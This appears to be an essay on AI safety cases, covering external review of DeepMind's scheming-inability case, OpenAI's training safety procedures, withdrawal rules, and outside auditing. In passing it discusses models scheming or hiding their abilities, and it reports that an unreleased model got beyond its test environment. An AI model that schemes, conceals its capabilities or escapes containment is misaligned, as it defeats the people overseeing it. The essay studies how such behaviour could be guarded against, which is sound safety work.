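*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what outsiders can still do. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett led this review too, with a different team. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on what it had published. They first read the case independently and noted their concerns. They then worked out their own routes to severe harm and split the argument into two branches, which two members checked separately before swapping. Finally, they built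 the three most promising arguments for the opposite conclusion.

The reviewers found that DeepMind's case did not include a period of validity or describe an observation that would invalidate it. In its model card, the company assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the dangerous level either. This is a kind of expiry rule, but it works only if capability grows slowly enough between tests. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is trying to speed up some of that growth, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful. A developer in this position should expect its inability argument to fail eventually, and it has better information than anyone else about when that will happen.

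The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was only research, withdrawing it would not affect any deployment decision.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI describes how it wants to challenge its own arguments before and during training. The company calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

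*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes a procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. Another team member writes a *dissent report*, which sets out any weaknesses in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team responsible for the training run must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

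Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote at stopping a bad run because one sceptic is enough. If each of three leaders independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But all three read the same documents and work for the same company, so the true figure would be closer to 50%. The dissent report is therefore the more important safeguard, since it can give the leaders information that the training team left out.

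A dissent report is useful only to the extent that its author is free to disagree. In their October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI's abrupt dismissal of all three from its safety staff has left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. This is their account of a disputed event, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But if they are even partly right, the author of the next dissent report may understate their disagreement, and readers would be unable to tell. Using an outside author, who has no job at the company to lose, would reduce this problem.

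OpenAI also wants the leaders in charge of a training run to be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incidents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also give them a reason to hide incidents unless the reviews reward early reporting.

### Withdrawing an assumption

Israel had plenty of evidence against its Concept in October 1973 but did not revise it. Noticing a signpost is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to decide in advance how to respond to it.

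Barrett and colleagues use a strict rule from Assurance 2.0, an established method for writing and checking safety cases. When investigators uphold a doubt about a claim, they mark that claim and every claim above it in the tree as unsupported. If they can neither confirm nor dismiss the doubt, the claim stays unsupported. The developer therefore can't keep relying on an assumption just because the evidence against it is inconclusive. In the earlier five-line safety case, an unresolved doubt about line 5 would leave the top claim unsupported even if the other lines were unaffected.

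The rule covers what happens to the argument but not to the model. For training, OpenAI has a plan to pause every affected run when someone finds a problem that could void the safety case, such as a new security hole. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI had recent reason to want such rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had got beyond its test environment earlier in 2026 and that the company had slowed its training in response.

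Both rules have sensible defaults. The pause is automatic, so nobody needs the courage to order it. The prepared plan applies when a finding *could* void the case, so staff don't have to prove that it does. Deciding which findings qualify is difficult because a manager under pressure can nearly always argue that a new problem is minor. There is much less room for argument if the safety case already names the observation that would refute each assumption.

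Taking a released product offline is harder than pausing a training run. A company loses money and time when it pauses a run, but customers may never notice. The cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined includes the claim that the developer will take its model offline within a day of the top claim becoming false. Their AI panel estimated a 67% chance that commercial incentives discourage a shutdown. The worry is reasonable, though the figure deserves little weight.

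Smaller steps would make withdrawal easier to carry out. In the misuse example, the developer could commit to the following before release:

- At a measured delay of 16 weeks, it starts repairs and tells its outside reviewers.
- At 13.5 weeks, it switches to the stricter safeguards, even though they will annoy ordinary users.
- If a universal jailbreak becomes public, the assistant stops discussing the subject until a retest gives an acceptable result.

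The person who monitors an assumption's signposts should not be someone who wrote the assumption or whose launch depends on it. A developer should reinstate a withdrawn assumption only with new evidence and a new expiry date.

### Public predictions as signposts

A developer chooses its own signposts, so it may choose ones that are unlikely to embarrass it. Outsiders can add theirs by publishing predictions. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to the first major terrorist attack with AI help. It then makes nine predictions, which it describes as falsifiable, about how such an attack might happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means.

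For each of the nine predictions, a company could check whether any assumption in its safety case would be false if the prediction came true. If none would be, that is reassuring. If one would be, the company knows that informed outsiders expect that assumption to fail, and it can look for evidence before the predicted event happens.

Predictions about how an attack will happen come too late to serve as warnings, though, because nobody can score them until an attack has happened. A developer needs predictions about earlier events, each with a date and a probability, such as "There is a 5% chance that someone publishes a universal jailbreak for this model before 30 April 2027." One such event would be weak evidence of a mistake, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but a set of predictions is more informative. If a developer publishes ten independent predictions at 5% each and its probabilities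 are right, three or more of the events will happen only about 1% of the time. Three would therefore be good evidence that the developer underestimates its attackers in general, and a reason to distrust assumptions that nobody has tested yet.

This works only if the predictions are fairly independent. A single powerful new attack tool could make several come true at once, which would be a reason to worry about that tool but not necessarily about the company's judgement in other areas.

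### Does it all come down to judgement?

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, criticises proposals to let companies continue development only while auditors accept their safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" about complicated documents, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models.

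Westover also objects to the timing, likening a company that plans to stop once a model looks dangerous to a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. And some dangers don't depend on deployment, such as someone stealing a company's methods and using them carelessly.

The first objection has good support. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small fragment of a cyber safety case. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold, so they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. They doubt that anyone could reach that level for claims about the future, and a full safety case has many more components. They also suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might work better than one long chain.

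Feakins and colleagues offer the most direct reply. They also find current AI safety cases limited, but conclude that developers should borrow from industries with decades of experience writing them. Judgement is unavoidable in those industries too. Stating an assumption explicitly at least lets someone challenge the judgement behind it, and setting an expiry date in advance limits how long a bad judgement can last. This reply is convincing for an assumption like the 13.5-week premise, but weaker for a claim that a very capable model isn't hiding its abilities, because no established industry has had to make a claim like that.

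OpenAI's guidelines answer part of the objection about timing, since they apply before and during training as well as at deployment. They don't stop a thief from using what the company has already learned. The expiry calculation answers another part by setting the alarm early enough to leave time for repairs, but it also shows where Westover is right. If capability doubles every two and a half months and repairs take five months, a fourfold margin is already at its alarm level on release day.

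Westover would prefer simple limits for now, such as a rule that companies may not use a model for AI research until six months after they make it, or a cap on the computing power they spend on such research. Choosing the six months also takes judgement, but an inspector can check whether a company has followed the rule without settling what its model can do. The two approaches can also be combined. If a limit lengthened the doubling time from two and a half months to five, the same fourfold margin would last ten months and leave five months before the alarm.

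### Can outsiders check the evidence?

Reviewers also need specific claims and evidence to assess. Ajeya Cotra, who works on independent investigations of AI companies at METR, thinks people are discussing auditing before there is enough evidence to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The unquantified "very low" and "somewhat likely" in Anthropic's reports are a fair example of the first problem.

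Cotra proposes producing far more evidence before trying to verify anything. Companies would publish more of their data, and outside investigators would form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could contribute, and readers could judge whether the investigators were competent. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident fell short of this because it described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as METR can.

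Many claims about human attackers are vague because companies write them vaguely, and filling in fields such as access, attempts and expiry would fix this without waiting for new science. But Cotra's point holds for a model that might be concealing its abilities, because a developer can't sensibly choose what observation would refute a claim about it until someone has worked out what concealment would look like.

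Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a full account of which attacks nearly defeated a safeguard would help the next attacker. The US nuclear regulator publishes a general description of the threat and lets inspectors see the numbers, and AI companies could do the same for misuse. Cotra writes about loss of control, where publication usually carries less of this risk, so the case for openness is stronger.

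Published evidence also has to be about the deployed system. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) notes that outsiders currently can't confirm that the model in an evaluation is the one they are using, or that the transcripts are complete. Tang compares this with some operating systems that have reproducible builds, where each component has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so others can check that they have the same version. A developer could publish such a fingerprint for a model's weights without releasing the weights, and auditors could confirm that the tested model matches the deployed one.

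A matching fingerprint would not show that the safeguards were running. To check that, outsiders would need permission to send their own test requests through every route to the model, at times the company doesn't choose.
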